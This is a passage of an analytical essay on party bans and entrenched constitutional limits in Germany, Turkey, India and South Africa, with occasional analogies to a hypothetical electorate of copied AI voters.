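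The AfD's prospects are no longer in doubt, so the legal dispute is about its aims. In August 2026 at least 1,051 lawyers signed an open letter calling for an immediate application to ban the party, arguing that its policies violate human dignity and democracy, according to ntv's *Über 1000 Juristen fordern Verbotsverfahren gegen die AfD* (2026). Supporters of a ban often cite a meeting in Potsdam in November 2023, where AfD politicians and other far-right activists discussed pressing German citizens from immigrant families to leave the country. Correctiv, the newsroom that exposed the meeting, follows the arguments on both sides in *Debatte um AfD-Verbot*.

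Citizenship matters so much here because, under the NPD judgment, a party can demand fewer immigrants or faster deportations without threatening the basic order, but not fewer rights for some citizens because of their ancestry. The Court would have to decide whether the AfD as a whole wants such unequal rights or only some of its members do, and the party's programme alone is unlikely to settle this. Saxony-Anhalt's domestic intelligence service has classified the party's branch there as right-wing extremist since 2023, but the Court would make its own assessment.

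Some politicians therefore want to target only part of the party. In August 2026 Cem Özdemir, the Green minister-president of Baden-Württemberg, and Boris Pistorius, the Social Democratic defence minister, proposed proceedings against the AfD's ethnic-nationalist wing, concentrating on its branches in four eastern states. The interior ministries could not do this on their own because, according to another paper by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages (2015), authorities cannot strip one branch of a national party of its party status and ban it as an ordinary association. The Court can limit a ban to an independent part of a party, but it has never done so, and members of a banned branch might join another one.

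Opponents of an application to ban the AfD give several reasons. Chancellor Friedrich Merz says that the legal hurdles are very high, although he does not rule out action against the party's ethnic-nationalist wing. Boris Rhein, the Christian Democratic leader of Hesse, warns that a case could take years and still fail, and Markus Söder of Bavaria fears that it would make martyrs of the AfD. The legal scholar Frauke Rostalski objects that a ban would remove a competitor instead of answering it, and would not address the worries about migration and the economy that brought it voters. In a May 2026 poll cited by Correctiv, 47% of respondents opposed a ban and 38% favoured one.

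Rhein's seems to me the most serious legal argument, but it also applies to waiting. The risk of failure comes from the evidence and the six-vote rule, and neither will improve simply because the AfD grows. Rostalski's point about voters is harder to answer. A ban would vacate 151 seats in the Bundestag, but the 10.3 million people who voted for the party in 2025 could still vote.

The result in Saxony-Anhalt has shifted the debate but not settled it. Two days after the election, Hendrik Wüst, the Christian Democratic leader of North Rhine-Westphalia, called for a federal and state working group to examine all the legal options, including those short of a ban. BBC's *German court ban on state funding for Heimat* (2024) described one of these, the funding ban imposed on Die Heimat, as a possible model for the AfD. In November Bremen's interior senator, Eva Högl, said she wanted to apply for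 a ban through the Bundesrat, according to *Högl will AfD-Verbotsantrag über Bundesrat stellen* (2026). Tageblatt's *Debatte über AfD-Verbot* (2026) reports that several Social Democratic interior ministers have called for the authorities to examine a case.

By early December 2026 none of the three bodies had applied for a ban on the AfD. Even supporters of an application disagree about which votes they would accept. *Özdemir will AfD-Verbotsprüfung ohne Berliner Linken-Stimmen* (2026) reports that Özdemir does not want an application to depend on a Berlin government led by the Left party. Alice Weidel, one of the AfD's two leaders, expects an application in 2027, according to MOZ's *„Sie werden es probieren“* (2026). If the case took as long as the second NPD case, the judgment would come after the next federal election, which is due by early 2029.

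### Turkey: the bans on Welfare and Virtue

Germany is debating a party ban. Turkey's Constitutional Court has closed more than twenty parties since the 1960s, including one that had just led the government.

Turkey's 1982 constitution, drafted under military rule, declares the country a secular republic and forbids parties to act against that principle. The chief public prosecutor at the Court of Cassation, Turkey's highest ordinary court, brings cases to close parties and can do so against the government's wishes. This avoids a weakness of the German system, where a party that controlled the government and both chambers of parliament could prevent any application to ban it, but it also lets one unelected official put a governing party on trial.

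The Welfare Party, an Islamist party led by Necmettin Erbakan, came first in the election of December 1995 with 21.4% of the vote. Erbakan became prime minister the following June in a coalition with a centre-right party. In February 1997 the generals on the National Security Council gave him a list of demands to protect secularism, and in May the prosecutor filed a case to close the party. Erbakan resigned in June under pressure from the military. On 16 January 1998 the Constitutional Court closed the party by nine votes to two and barred Erbakan and five others from party politics for five years.

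Most of Welfare's deputies kept their seats, because Turkish law removed only those whose own words or acts had caused the closure. They moved to the Virtue Party, which their allies had founded a month before the judgment. Virtue won 15.4% of the vote in 1999. That May, one of its new deputies, Merve Kavakçı, arrived to take her oath in a headscarf, and secular deputies shouted until she left the chamber. The prosecutor filed a case against the party within days. On 22 June 2001 the Court closed Virtue too, for activities against secularism.

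Erbakan challenged Welfare's closure at the European Court of Human Rights. In July 2001, a chamber of the court ruled by four votes to three in *Refah Partisi v. Turkey* that the closure had not violated the freedom of association. The Grand Chamber of seventeen judges agreed unanimously on 13 February 2003.

The Grand Chamber relied on three kinds of statement by Welfare's leaders. Erbakan had proposed letting citizens choose a legal system according to their religion. Several politicians had called for Islamic law, which the judges considered incompatible with democracy. Some had also spoken ambiguously about using force, including Erbakan, who asked in 1994 whether the change would be peaceful or bloody. None of this was in the party's programme, and many of the speeches dated from before it took office. The three judges who dissented from the earlier Chamber judgment gave weight to both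 facts, and to the lack of any sign that the party had tried to carry out such plans in government.

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg requires plausible evidence that the risk to democracy is "sufficiently imminent", which seems stricter than the German condition that success be possible. Welfare easily met the Strasbourg test. The judges cited a January 1997 poll that put the party at 38% and projected 67% at an election about four years later. A projection that far ahead is close to guesswork, but the judges also held that a state need not wait until a party takes power and begins to carry out its plans. The court found a violation in most of the other Turkish party closures it reviewed.

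By the time the Grand Chamber ruled, politicians from the same movement were governing Turkey again. The movement had split after Virtue's closure. Erbakan's loyalists founded the Felicity Party, and a younger group around Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and Abdullah Gül founded the Justice and Development Party (AKP). In November 2002 the AKP won 34.3% of the vote and Felicity 2.5%.

The AKP's share of the vote brought it 363 of the 550 seats, four short of two thirds. A party needed 10% of the national vote to enter parliament, and about 45% of the votes went to parties and candidates that won no seats. The generals had introduced this threshold to keep parliament stable and small parties out.

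### Turkey in 2008: one vote, and an annulled amendment

The AKP was re-elected in July 2007 with 46.6% of the vote, and seven months later it tried to end the ban on headscarves at universities. On 9 February 2008 parliament passed two amendments by 411 votes to 103, with help from a nationalist opposition party. Neither amendment mentioned headscarves. One required equal treatment in the use of public services, and the other forbade depriving anyone of higher education except for a reason expressly laid down by law.

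Turkey's eternity clause is wider than Germany's in that it covers secularism. Article 4 forbids amending the first three articles, which define Turkey as a democratic and secular republic. But the constitution lets the Constitutional Court review only the form of an amendment, meaning whether it won the required majorities in parliament and whether the ban on rushed debate was respected. The drafters wanted to stop the Court from annulling amendments for their content, as it had done with several in the 1970s.

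On 5 June 2008 the Court annulled both amendments anyway, by nine votes to two. The majority reasoned that parliament has no power even to propose an amendment that would alter the first three articles, so making such a proposal is a defect of form. To decide whether a proposal has this defect, the judges must look at its content. The dissenters replied that this erased the limit on the Court's jurisdiction.

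I think the dissenters had the better reading of the text, but it would have left nobody to enforce the eternity clause. The German judges, who face no such restriction, have never annulled an amendment, while the Turkish judges annulled one that three quarters of parliament had supported.

Their victory was brief. In 2010 the Higher Education Council, whose chairman was by then friendly to the government, told Istanbul University not to remove students from class for breaking the dress code, and enforcement of the ban faded across the country. The amendment stayed void, but its supporters had achieved its aim.

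Meanwhile the prosecutor had asked the Court to close the AKP and to bar 71 people from party politics, including Erdoğan, then prime minister, and Gül, then president. On 30 July 2008, only four and a half months later, six of the eleven judges voted to close the party, one short of the seven required. Parliament had raised the threshold from a simple majority to three fifths in October 2001, a few months after the Virtue judgment, and had also let the Court cut a party's public funds instead of closing it. Ten judges agreed that the AKP had become a centre of anti-secular activity, and the Court took away half of its state funding for the year.

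Under the rule that applied to Welfare and Virtue, those six votes would have dissolved a party that nearly half the voters had chosen a year earlier. We can only guess what would have followed, though the movement had already rebuilt itself twice.

### The referendums of 2010 and 2017

In response, the AKP's leaders sent parliament a package of amendments in 2010 that enlarged the Court from eleven regular members to seventeen. The president would choose fourteen of them, mostly from candidates nominated by other courts and public bodies, and parliament would elect three. The package also raised the majority the Court needed to close a party or annul an amendment from three fifths to two thirds.

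Another article would have required a parliamentary committee's permission before the prosecutor could open a closure case, giving politicians control over which parties faced trial. It received 327 votes, three fewer than it needed, because some of the AKP's own deputies did not support it. The rest of the package went to a referendum on 12 September 2010, and 57.9% of voters approved it. Many liberals voted yes, and European institutions welcomed much of the package, since the old Court had been hard to defend as restrained.

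The second referendum made much larger changes. In July 2016 part of the army attempted a coup, and the government declared a state of emergency and removed thousands of judges and prosecutors. Those arrested included two members of the Constitutional Court, whose colleagues voted to dismiss them. On 16 April 2017, with the emergency still in force, 51.4% of voters approved amendments that abolished the office of prime minister and gave its powers to the president. The amendments also allowed the president to lead a party and reduced the Court to fifteen members, of whom the president chooses twelve.

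Both packages complied with the amendment rules. Neither changed the eternity clause or the first three articles it protects, so the constitution still declares Turkey a secular republic and forbids amending that declaration. But Erdoğan's party gained control over appointing the judges who interpret the clause.

### Whether the bans moderated the successor or delayed it

Defenders of the Turkish bans can point to how different the AKP was from Welfare. Erbakan had wanted an alliance of Muslim countries as an alternative to the West. Erdoğan's party called itself conservative and democratic, and it passed enough reforms for the European Union to open membership talks in October 2005. It also dropped the idea of separate legal systems. In the 2002 election, voters could choose directly between the movement's old wing and its new one, and the new one won about fourteen times as many votes.

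The timing partly supports this account. In May 2000 Gül narrowly lost the leadership of Virtue to Erbakan's candidate, so the reformers were already strong before the second ban, though not before the first. But they had other reasons to change. The generals had forced Erbakan out before the judges ruled, the European Union had accepted Turkey as a candidate in December 1999, and a financial crisis in 2001 discredited the parties in government. Nobody can separate the effect of the bans from that of these events.

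The opposing claim is that the bans achieved little beyond delay. The Court had closed Erbakan's first party in 1971, and the military regime dissolved his second after the 1980 coup, yet every successor except Virtue eventually won more votes than the party before it. The AKP won election four years and ten months after Welfare was closed, and fifteen years later it had rewritten the system of government.

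This account is also too simple, because it treats the AKP's government in 2017 as a late version of what Welfare had planned. The Strasbourg judges had feared Islamic law and separate legal systems for each religion. Turkey got neither, but it did get a president with few checks, which had worried Welfare's opponents less. The bans may have helped to moderate the movement's religious programme, but they do not seem to have made its leaders more willing to accept limits on their power. The Constitutional Court came close to banning the AKP in 2008, which gave those leaders a strong reason to want a different court.

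Turkey's pro-Kurdish parties underwent no such transformation. The Court closed the main ones in 1993, 1994, 2003 and 2009, and their politicians founded a successor each time. In June 2015 the latest of these parties won 13.1% of the vote, enough to clear the threshold that had kept its predecessors out. Its voters shared an identity and grievances that a court could not remove, which makes them a closer parallel to a digital electorate than the followers of an ideology would be.

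Germany's bans on the SRP and the KPD lasted because few people wanted either party back. Since 2017, the Federal Constitutional Court has no longer been able to ban a party as weak as the KPD was in 1956, unless the party uses violence or intimidation. Most of the parties it can still ban are like those Turkey closed, with enough voters to bring a successor to power.

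## India's basic structure doctrine

Turkey's judges lost control of their constitution's written eternity clause to a party that kept winning elections. India's constitution, in force since 1950, has no such clause, but its Supreme Court decided in 1973 that parliament may not amend the constitution in ways that destroy its "basic structure". The court has kept that limit since.

The constitution's text sets only procedural limits on amendments. Article 368 requires a special majority, as Singh explains in *Why the Two-Thirds Mark Matters in Parliament* (2026). In each house, an amendment needs the support of two thirds of the members voting and more than half of the total membership. Amendments that affect the federal system, such as the states' representation in parliament, also need the consent of half the state legislatures. Article 368 does not require a referendum, or an election or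 waiting period between the votes.

### Land reform and the Golaknath case

The dispute began when Indian states broke up large estates after independence. The owners sued because the constitution listed property among the fundamental rights. Parliament responded with amendments that protected the land laws, so the owners challenged the amendments too. They argued that an amendment counts as a "law" under Article 13, which forbids the state to make any law that takes away or reduces a fundamental right. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1951 and again in 1965.

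The Court reversed its position on 27 February 1967, in a case brought by the Golaknath family, who owned about 500 acres in Punjab. A state law let each family member keep only thirty acres. By six votes to five, the Court held that a constitutional amendment is a law under Article 13, so parliament could no longer reduce any fundamental right. To avoid undoing years of land reform, the majority left earlier amendments in force and applied the new rule only to future ones. The family therefore lost its land above the limit, even though the Court had accepted its argument about amendments.

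Indira Gandhi, prime minister since 1966, also lost Supreme Court cases over nationalising banks and ending payments to India's former princes. She called an early election, and in March 1971 her Congress party won 44% of the vote and 352 of the 518 seats in the Lok Sabha, the lower house, just over two thirds. By April 1972 parliament had amended the constitution to give itself explicit power to change any part of it, and had shielded some property redistribution laws from the courts.

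### Kesavananda: amending without destroying

Kesavananda Bharati, the head of a Hindu monastery in Kerala, challenged that state's land reforms and the constitutional amendments supporting them. Thirteen judges, the largest bench in the Court's history, heard 68 days of argument. On 24 April 1973 they overruled Golaknath and, by seven votes to six, replaced it with a different limit on the power to amend the constitution.

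Six judges held that the constitution as a whole implied limits on amendment, which protected its essential features and the core of the fundamental rights. Six others thought parliament could amend anything. Justice Hans Raj Khanna agreed with neither group entirely, so his opinion decided the case. He held that parliament could reduce fundamental rights, including the right to property, and he rejected the theory of implied limits. But he argued that the meaning of the word "amendment" limits the power, because the old constitution must survive in recognisable form. Parliament therefore could not use an amendment to turn the democracy into a dictatorship or a hereditary monarchy, however many members voted for it.

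Khanna's argument relies on less theory than Roznai's account of delegated power. By analogy, a lease that lets a tenant make alterations, such as knocking down a wall, does not let the tenant demolish the house. It is harder to decide which features of the constitution are basic. Chief Justice S.M. Sikri named the supremacy of the constitution, republican and democratic government, secularism, the separation of powers and federalism. Other judges in the majority gave different lists, and later judges have added to them.

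The idea had come partly from Germany. In a 1965 lecture in Varanasi, the German legal scholar Dietrich Conrad, who knew his own country's written clause, asked whether two thirds of parliament could bring back the Mughal emperors. A lawyer for the landowners then used the lecture in Golaknath.

In practice, the government won most of Kesavananda. The judges accepted that parliament could amend any article, and they upheld most of the protection for property laws. They struck down only a clause that stopped courts from asking whether a law really served its stated social aims, so the ruling gave Gandhi very little to defy.

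### The government's response

By convention, the most senior judge becomes chief justice. Sikri was about to retire, and within two days of the judgment the government replaced him with A.N. Ray, who had dissented. It passed over three judges senior to Ray, all from the majority, and all three resigned.

On 12 June 1975 the High Court in Allahabad annulled Gandhi's 1971 election to parliament because she had used government officials in her campaign. While her appeal was pending, her government declared a state of emergency and arrested opposition leaders. Parliament then passed the 39th Amendment, which declared the prime minister's election valid and barred the courts from reviewing it. The government met all of India's seemingly demanding amendment requirements in four days. Both houses, the required number of states and the president approved the amendment between 7 and 10 August, just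 before the Supreme Court was due to hear the appeal on 11 August.

On 7 November the Court annulled the part of the amendment that shielded Gandhi's election. Four of the five judges had dissented in Kesavananda, but the Court treated the case as binding. It still let Gandhi keep her seat, because parliament had also retrospectively changed the electoral law so that her conduct no longer broke it. Three days later Ray assembled thirteen judges to reconsider Kesavananda. Nobody could identify a party that had asked for this, and he dissolved the bench after two days of argument.

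### Detention, the 42nd Amendment and the 1977 election

The government detained more than 100,000 people during the Emergency. Many of them asked the high courts for release, arguing that their detention was unlawful even under the emergency rules, and nine high courts agreed to hear their cases. On 28 April 1976, in *ADM Jabalpur v. Shivkant Shukla*, the Supreme Court held by four votes to one that detainees could not challenge their detention at all as long as the Emergency suspended enforcement of the right to life and liberty, even if an official had acted illegally or out of malice. The government's lawyer had conceded that, on this view, there would be no remedy even if a policeman killed someone over a private grudge.

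In January 1977 the government passed over Khanna, the only dissenter in ADM Jabalpur, and made M.H. Beg, who had voted with the majority, chief justice. Khanna resigned. The case concerned detention, not a constitutional amendment, but it is the best evidence of how little the Court was prepared to resist the government at that point. The Court formally overruled the decision in 2017.

Parliament extended its own life beyond its five-year term, which ended in March 1976. At the end of that year, with many opposition members in prison, it passed the 42nd Amendment. The amendment declared that no court could question any constitutional amendment on any ground, and that parliament's amending power had no limits. It also gave laws pursuing the constitution's social goals priority over the rights to equality and freedom.

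A less notorious part of the 42nd Amendment froze each state's share of seats in the Lok Sabha at the level of the 1971 census, so that states that had slowed their birth rates would not lose seats to states that hadn't. Later parliaments extended the freeze until the first census after 2026. India has thus withheld extra seats from the states with the fastest-growing populations for half a century, without limiting anyone's right to vote.

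Gandhi unexpectedly called an election for March 1977. Congress won 154 of the 542 seats, and she lost her own. The new coalition repealed much of the 42nd Amendment and made emergencies harder to declare. It also proposed requiring a referendum to change the constitution's basic features, which would have given the people a recognised way to make changes that parliament could not. Congress still controlled the upper house, the Rajya Sabha, and blocked this proposal, so the ban on review of amendments stayed in the text.

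### Minerva Mills and the judges' own appointments

A textile company whose mill the government had nationalised brought the next case, *Minerva Mills Ltd. & Ors. v. Union of India & Ors* (1980). The Supreme Court of India had to decide whether parliament had exceeded its amending power with section 4 of the 42nd Amendment, which gave the social goals priority over rights, and section 55, which contained the ban on review. The Court annulled section 55 unanimously and section 4 by four votes to one. It announced the result in May 1980, four months after Gandhi had returned to office with 353 seats, and gave its reasons on 31 July.

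Chief Justice Y.V. Chandrachud reasoned that parliament cannot use its limited amending power to give itself an unlimited one. The limit is itself part of the basic structure, so the doctrine protects itself from amendment, unlike most eternity clauses. Chandrachud had dissented in Kesavananda and voted with the government in ADM Jabalpur, so his conversion is good evidence of how settled the doctrine had become. In 2007 Chief Justice Y.K. Sabharwal, writing for nine judges, described it simply as the test for the validity of constitutional amendments.

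The Court's boldest use of the doctrine concerned its own membership. Under the constitution, the president appoints judges after consulting the chief justice. In 1993 the Court read "consultation" to mean that the senior judges' choice normally binds the government, and a group of them known as the collegium has picked new judges since. In August 2014 parliament passed the 99th Amendment, which transferred the choice to a commission of three judges, the law minister and two "eminent persons". Nobody in either house voted against it, and more than half the states ratified it. On 16 October 2015 the Court annulled it by four votes to one, a result that Arun Jaitley, then finance minister, called a "tyranny of the unelected". The majority held that judicial independence is part of the basic structure and requires judges to control appointments, which they might have lost because any two members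 of the commission could veto a candidate.

### The objection that judges invented the limit

The constitution's drafters chose not to write an eternity clause, and there is good evidence that they did not think the constitution implied one. The Constituent Assembly, which wrote the constitution, stayed on as a provisional parliament until 1952, and in 1951 it amended the rights to property, equality and free speech that it had adopted less than two years earlier. Its members were better placed than anyone to know what the amending power covered. Critics add that the basic structure has no fixed contents, so parliament finds out that an amendment is forbidden only after passing it.

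Khanna's version of the doctrine holds up fairly well against the first point. He would have allowed the 1951 amendment, because it narrowed some rights but left a recognisable constitution in place. His reading also gives the word "amendment" its ordinary meaning, whereas his opponents had to accept that parliament could lawfully abolish elections by amendment.

The second point is harder to answer, especially after the 2015 case, in which the judges used a limit they had defined themselves to protect an appointment system they had also created. Their worry about judicial independence was still reasonable, since the government had promoted its preferred judges over more senior colleagues in 1973 and 1977. But independence does not obviously require judges to choose their own colleagues, and most democracies, including Germany, leave that choice largely to politicians.

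India's experience counts against the argument that requiring a two-thirds vote in the legislature protects the constitution well enough without a further limit from the courts. In 1971 a party with 44% of the vote won two thirds of the seats in the Lok Sabha, and in 1976 some of the people who might have blocked an amendment were in jail.

### Criticism and a new amendment in 2025 and 2026

Politicians still sometimes attack the doctrine. Jagdeep Dhankhar, then India's vice-president, publicly questioned Kesavananda in 2023 and declared in April 2025 that the constitution recognises no authority above parliament. Chief Justice B.R. Gavai answered the next month that the constitution is supreme over all three branches of government.

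Serving judges continue to defend the Court's role. Chief Justice Surya Kant said on 2 December 2026 that fundamental rights cannot depend on what an electoral majority prefers, though he also warned courts against taking over the work of government, according to Business Standard's *Fundamental rights don't depend on preferences of electoral majority* (2026). At the same event, Justice B.V. Nagarathna was more worried about judicial passivity, and asked whether it might be as dangerous as overreach when constitutional limits are under threat, Roy reports in *Election victories do not relieve governments of obligation to exercise power* (2026).

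They spoke in the week that parliament passed a large change to the electoral system, the 132nd Amendment Bill, which raises the maximum size of the Lok Sabha to 850 seats. The Lok Sabha approved it on 1 December by 363 votes to 166, according to LiveLaw's *Delimitation : Lok Sabha Passes Constitution 132nd Amendment Bill By 363-166* (2026). That was ten votes more than it needed. The government's earlier bills had fallen short of two thirds on 17 April, according to Hindustan Times' *Law & politics* (2026), so the supermajority rule delayed the plan by less than eight months.

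The Rajya Sabha then passed the bill on 3 December by 177 votes to 65, and it now needs ratification by at least half the state legislatures, according to Outlook India's *Women's Reservation Package Moves To States After Parliament Clears Bills*. The package also reserves a third of legislative seats for women and starts a new redrawing of constituencies. Manish Tewari, a Congress politician, argues that the bill conflicts with Article 81, which governs the make-up of the Lok Sabha, according to The New Indian Express' *Manish Tewari challenges validity of 132nd amendment bill* (2026). That objection rests on the constitution's text, whereas a basic structure challenge would have to show that the new distribution of seats damages democracy or federalism.

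### Why the doctrine survived

Abhay Oka, who retired from the Supreme Court in 2025, says Kesavananda "saved democracy in India", according to Governance Now's *The Constitution cannot be altered* (2026). On this view, the doctrine lasted because politicians respected the Court. Several events support this view. Gandhi was back in power when the Court decided Minerva Mills. Her son Rajiv won more than three quarters of the contested Lok Sabha seats in December 1984 and left the doctrine alone. In 2015 the government complied with a judgment that annulled an amendment nobody in parliament had voted against.

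But the Court's authority was weak in January 1977. The constitution now forbade review of amendments, a dissenter from Kesavananda was about to become chief justice, and the judge whose vote had decided that case was leaving. Had Gandhi won in March, she could have kept choosing chief justices until one managed to overrule Kesavananda. She lost less than three months after the 42nd Amendment became law, so the Court never had to enforce the doctrine against a determined majority that stayed in power. Later politicians were also in a weaker position to attack the doctrine, because no party won a majority of Lok Sabha seats at any election from 1989 to 2009.

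The election therefore better explains how the doctrine survived the 1970s, while the Court's authority matters more for the decades since. By giving the government most of what it wanted in 1973 and letting Gandhi keep her seat in 1975, the judges delayed a confrontation they would probably have lost. Voters then turned against Congress, whose share of the vote fell from 44% to about 35%. A court facing a digital majority could also delay, but if that electorate were still growing and consisted largely of copies with the same motives, each election would probably produce a larger majority than the last.

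## South Africa's entrenched voting rights, 1951 to 1957

South Africa's judges faced a government that kept winning elections, and the entrenched rule in dispute determined who could vote in them. India's Supreme Court, by contrast, did not have to resist for long, because voters removed the government that was attacking it.

### What the 1909 constitution protected

Four British colonies became the Union of South Africa in 1910. In the Cape, men of any race could vote if they met property and literacy tests. The Transvaal and the Orange River Colony gave the vote only to white men, and Natal's rules in practice excluded almost everyone except white men. Each colony kept its own system when it became a province.

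Section 35 of the *South Africa Act, 1909*, the Union's constitution, let Parliament change voting qualifications by ordinary law, but a law that disqualified people in the Cape because of their race or colour needed the votes of two thirds of all members of the House of Assembly and the Senate at a joint sitting. Section 152 required the same majority to repeal section 35, the guarantee of equality between English and Dutch, or section 152 itself. A simple majority therefore could not repeal the protection first and then disqualify the voters.

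But only white people could sit in either house, so the Cape's Black and Coloured voters ("Coloured" is the South African term for people of mixed descent) depended on white politicians to make up the blocking third.

In the House of Commons in August 1909, Ramsay MacDonald, later Britain's first Labour prime minister, called the two-thirds rule "no safeguard at all" (Hansard, 1909). He calculated that if the other three provinces voted together, they would need only nine of the Cape's representatives to reach two thirds. Colonel Seely, speaking for the government, answered that he could find no precedent for disfranchising a whole race. Another member, R. W. Essex, proposed requiring two thirds of the Cape's own representatives instead, which would have given the veto to politicians who needed Black and Coloured votes, but the government had already said it would accept no amendments.

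In the same debate, Philip Snowden asked whether the new Parliament could give women the vote by a simple majority, and the attorney general said it could. Adding voters was therefore much easier than removing them. In 1930 Parliament gave the vote to white women only, and in 1931 it dropped the property and literacy tests for white men. Neither law took the vote from anyone, but both reduced the weight of the Black and Coloured vote. By 1956, according to Ausi's *The Story of the Coloured Vote, and the Myth of "Cape Liberalism"*, the Coloured vote had dwindled to little more than a token. Copied AI voters could likewise dilute the human vote without taking the vote from any human.

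### The removal of Black voters in 1936

J. B. M. Hertzog, prime minister from 1924, wanted to remove Black voters from the Cape's common roll, but he failed to get the required two-thirds majority at a joint sitting in 1929. In 1934 his party merged with the main opposition party, led by Jan Smuts, which gave him enough votes. On 6 April 1936 a joint sitting passed his bill by 169 votes to 11. The communist newspaper Umsebenzi reported the result in *Hertzog's Native Bill Passed* (1936) and noted with disgust that all three Labour members had voted for the bill. The new law moved Black voters in the Cape to a separate roll, on which they could elect three white members of the Assembly.

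The rule had lasted almost 26 years, and Hertzog's government followed it fully. It had delayed changes to Black voters' rights, but it could not prevent them once the large white parties agreed on them.

One of the affected voters sued anyway. In *Ndlwana v. Hofmeyr* (1937), the Appellate Division, South Africa's highest court, ruled in effect that the 1909 Act no longer bound Parliament. Britain had given up its power over South African legislation in the Statute of Westminster of 1931, and the judges reasoned that courts could not question how a sovereign parliament passed its laws. This part of the ruling made no practical difference at the time because Hertzog had won his two-thirds majority.

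### The 1951 Act and the Harris judgment

The National Party came to power in 1948 on a programme of apartheid. Together with a small ally, it held 79 of the 153 seats in the Assembly, far short of two thirds. Some 40,000 Coloured voters remained on the common roll, according to Uys in *The Senate Farce*, and that was enough to tip several Cape constituencies towards the opposition United Party.

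The prime minister, D. F. Malan, relied on the 1937 ruling. His Separate Representation of Voters Act passed each house separately by a simple majority and received the governor-general's assent on 15 June 1951. It moved Coloured voters to a separate roll with four white representatives of their own.

Four Coloured voters challenged the Act. The Supreme Court in Cape Town rejected their case in October 1951 because the 1937 ruling bound it. But on 20 March 1952, in *Harris and Others v. Minister of the Interior and Another* (1952), five judges of the Appellate Division unanimously annulled the Act.

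The judges did not deny that Parliament was sovereign. *Minister of the Interior v Harris*, a summary of the case, explains that they distinguished between what Parliament may do and how its parts must act to legislate. Parliament could remove Coloured voters, but for that purpose "Parliament" meant the two houses sitting together and voting by a two-thirds majority. The Assembly and the Senate had no power to do it by voting separately. The judges overruled the 1937 decision, partly because the court had reached it without hearing argument on the main point.

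Malan rejected the ruling the same day. According to liberalism.co.za's *Constitutional Crisis (1951-1955)*, he objected to "an appointed judicial authority" deciding whether laws passed by elected representatives were valid.

### Parliament as a court

A month later his government introduced the High Court of Parliament Bill. It turned all members of both houses into a court that could overturn, by simple majority, any Appellate Division judgment annulling an Act of Parliament. Horrell, in *A Survey of Race Relations in South Africa 1951–1952*, describes what followed. The bill became law on 3 June. Opposition members boycotted the new court, so only National Party politicians attended when it met in Pretoria on 26 August. Two days later it announced that it had set aside the Harris judgment.

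The Supreme Court in Cape Town annulled the High Court of Parliament Act the next day, and the Appellate Division agreed unanimously on 13 November. It held that the new body was simply Parliament under another name and therefore needed a two-thirds majority in a joint sitting to alter the entrenched sections. *Der Verfassungsstreit in der Südafrikanischen Union um das Wahlgesetz von 1951*, a 1953 German account of the dispute, cautiously called the judgment a provisional conclusion.

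Malan gave way, but still insisted the judges were wrong. An election was due in 1953, and if officials had used unlawful voters' rolls, a court might have annulled the results in the Cape and cast doubt on the new parliament. Coloured voters therefore stayed on the common roll for the election on 15 April 1953. The National Party won anyway, with 94 of 156 seats.

Malan then sought the missing votes from his opponents. In September 1953 he fell 16 votes short at a joint sitting, according to *Cape Voting Bill*, a newspaper report from Cape Town. He also proposed splitting the appeal court in two, but withdrew that bill. In 1954 he lost again at another joint sitting. Right-wing rebels from the United Party were willing to help him, but there were too few of them. Malan retired later that year.

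The two-thirds rule worked in these years because white politicians disagreed. The United Party benefited from Coloured votes, although it did not champion equality. Many of its English-speaking supporters also feared that a government that could ignore section 35 could ignore the guarantee for their language.

### How the Senate Act produced two thirds

J. G. Strijdom, Malan's successor, stopped looking for votes and created new seats, starting with the court. A 1955 law raised the number of judges who sat in cases about the validity of Acts of Parliament from five to eleven, which let the government appoint more.

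Parliament turned next to the Senate, which section 25 of the 1909 Act allowed it to reorganise once the Union was ten years old. Section 152 did not list section 25 among the provisions that needed two thirds, so a simple majority in each house was enough. TIME reported that the Assembly approved the Senate Bill at its second reading by 91 votes to 61. *Senate Bill Passed* (1955), in the New Zealand newspaper the Press, reported that the Senate passed it in June by 24 to 15. Those 115 votes would have fallen 23 short of two thirds of the two houses combined.

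The Senate Act enlarged the upper house from 48 members to 89. It raised the number of government-nominated senators from eight to sixteen and gave the two largest provinces many more seats. Each province's members of the Assembly and provincial council had previously elected its senators by proportional representation, but the Act gave all of a province's seats to its majority party. The National Party won 57 of the 65 provincial seats, losing only Natal's eight.

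Horrell (1955), in *A Survey of Race Relations in South Africa 1954–1955*, gives the party strengths in the Assembly, which by then had 159 members, including the three whom Black voters elected. Combined with the figures for the two Senates, they show how the Act changed a joint sitting:

| | Before the Senate Act | After the Senate Act |
|---|---|---|
| Government seats in the Assembly | 94 of 159 | 94 of 159 |
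| Government seats in the Senate | 30 of 48 | 77 of 89 |
| Government votes in a joint sitting | 124 of 207 | 171 of 248 |
| Votes needed for two thirds | 138 | 166 |
| Result | 14 short | 5 to spare |

Each new loyal senator added one vote for the government but also raised the number required by two thirds of a vote, a net gain of a third. To make up a shortfall of 14, Strijdom would therefore have needed 42 extra loyal senators. The Act added 41, which on their own would have left him one vote short even if all were loyal. The winner-take-all rule made up the difference by cutting the opposition from 18 senators to 12.

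Strijdom also abolished the requirement that elected senators own property. According to Uys, the National Party charged would-be senators £20 each to apply, whether or not they got a seat.

The new Senate soon did what Strijdom had created it to do. Press' *Mixed-Blood Voters* (1956) reports that on the first day of the joint sitting in February 1956, the government defeated an opposition amendment by 170 votes to 65, and the Labour leader, Alexander Hepple, called the gathering "a packed Parliament and a fraud". The South Africa Act Amendment Act, which took effect on 2 March, validated the 1951 Act and removed the protection of the Cape franchise from sections 35 and 152. It also barred courts from reviewing Acts of Parliament, except in cases about the equality of the two official languages, which still required a two-thirds majority to change.

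### The Collins judgment

The United Party challenged both Acts in the names of two Coloured voters. In *Collins v. Minister of the Interior*, decided on 9 November 1956 and reported in 1957, the Appellate Division ruled for the government by ten votes to one.

Horrell summarises the reasoning in *A Survey of Race Relations in South Africa 1955–1956*. The voters argued that the guarantee in section 35 would be worthless unless it implied some limit on Parliament's power to rearrange the Senate. Chief Justice Albert Centlivres, who had written the Harris judgment, examined the two Acts separately. The Senate Act changed nobody's voting rights, and Parliament had express power to pass it. The 1956 Act changed voting rights, but it had won a two-thirds majority in a joint sitting. Centlivres concluded that if each step was lawful, the plan as a whole was lawful too, whatever its purpose.

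Oliver Schreiner, the only dissenter, thought the court should judge the plan as a whole. He held that a Senate created solely to supply a two-thirds majority was not a "House of Parliament" under section 152. In his view, its votes were as certain as if the Act had listed the senators by name.

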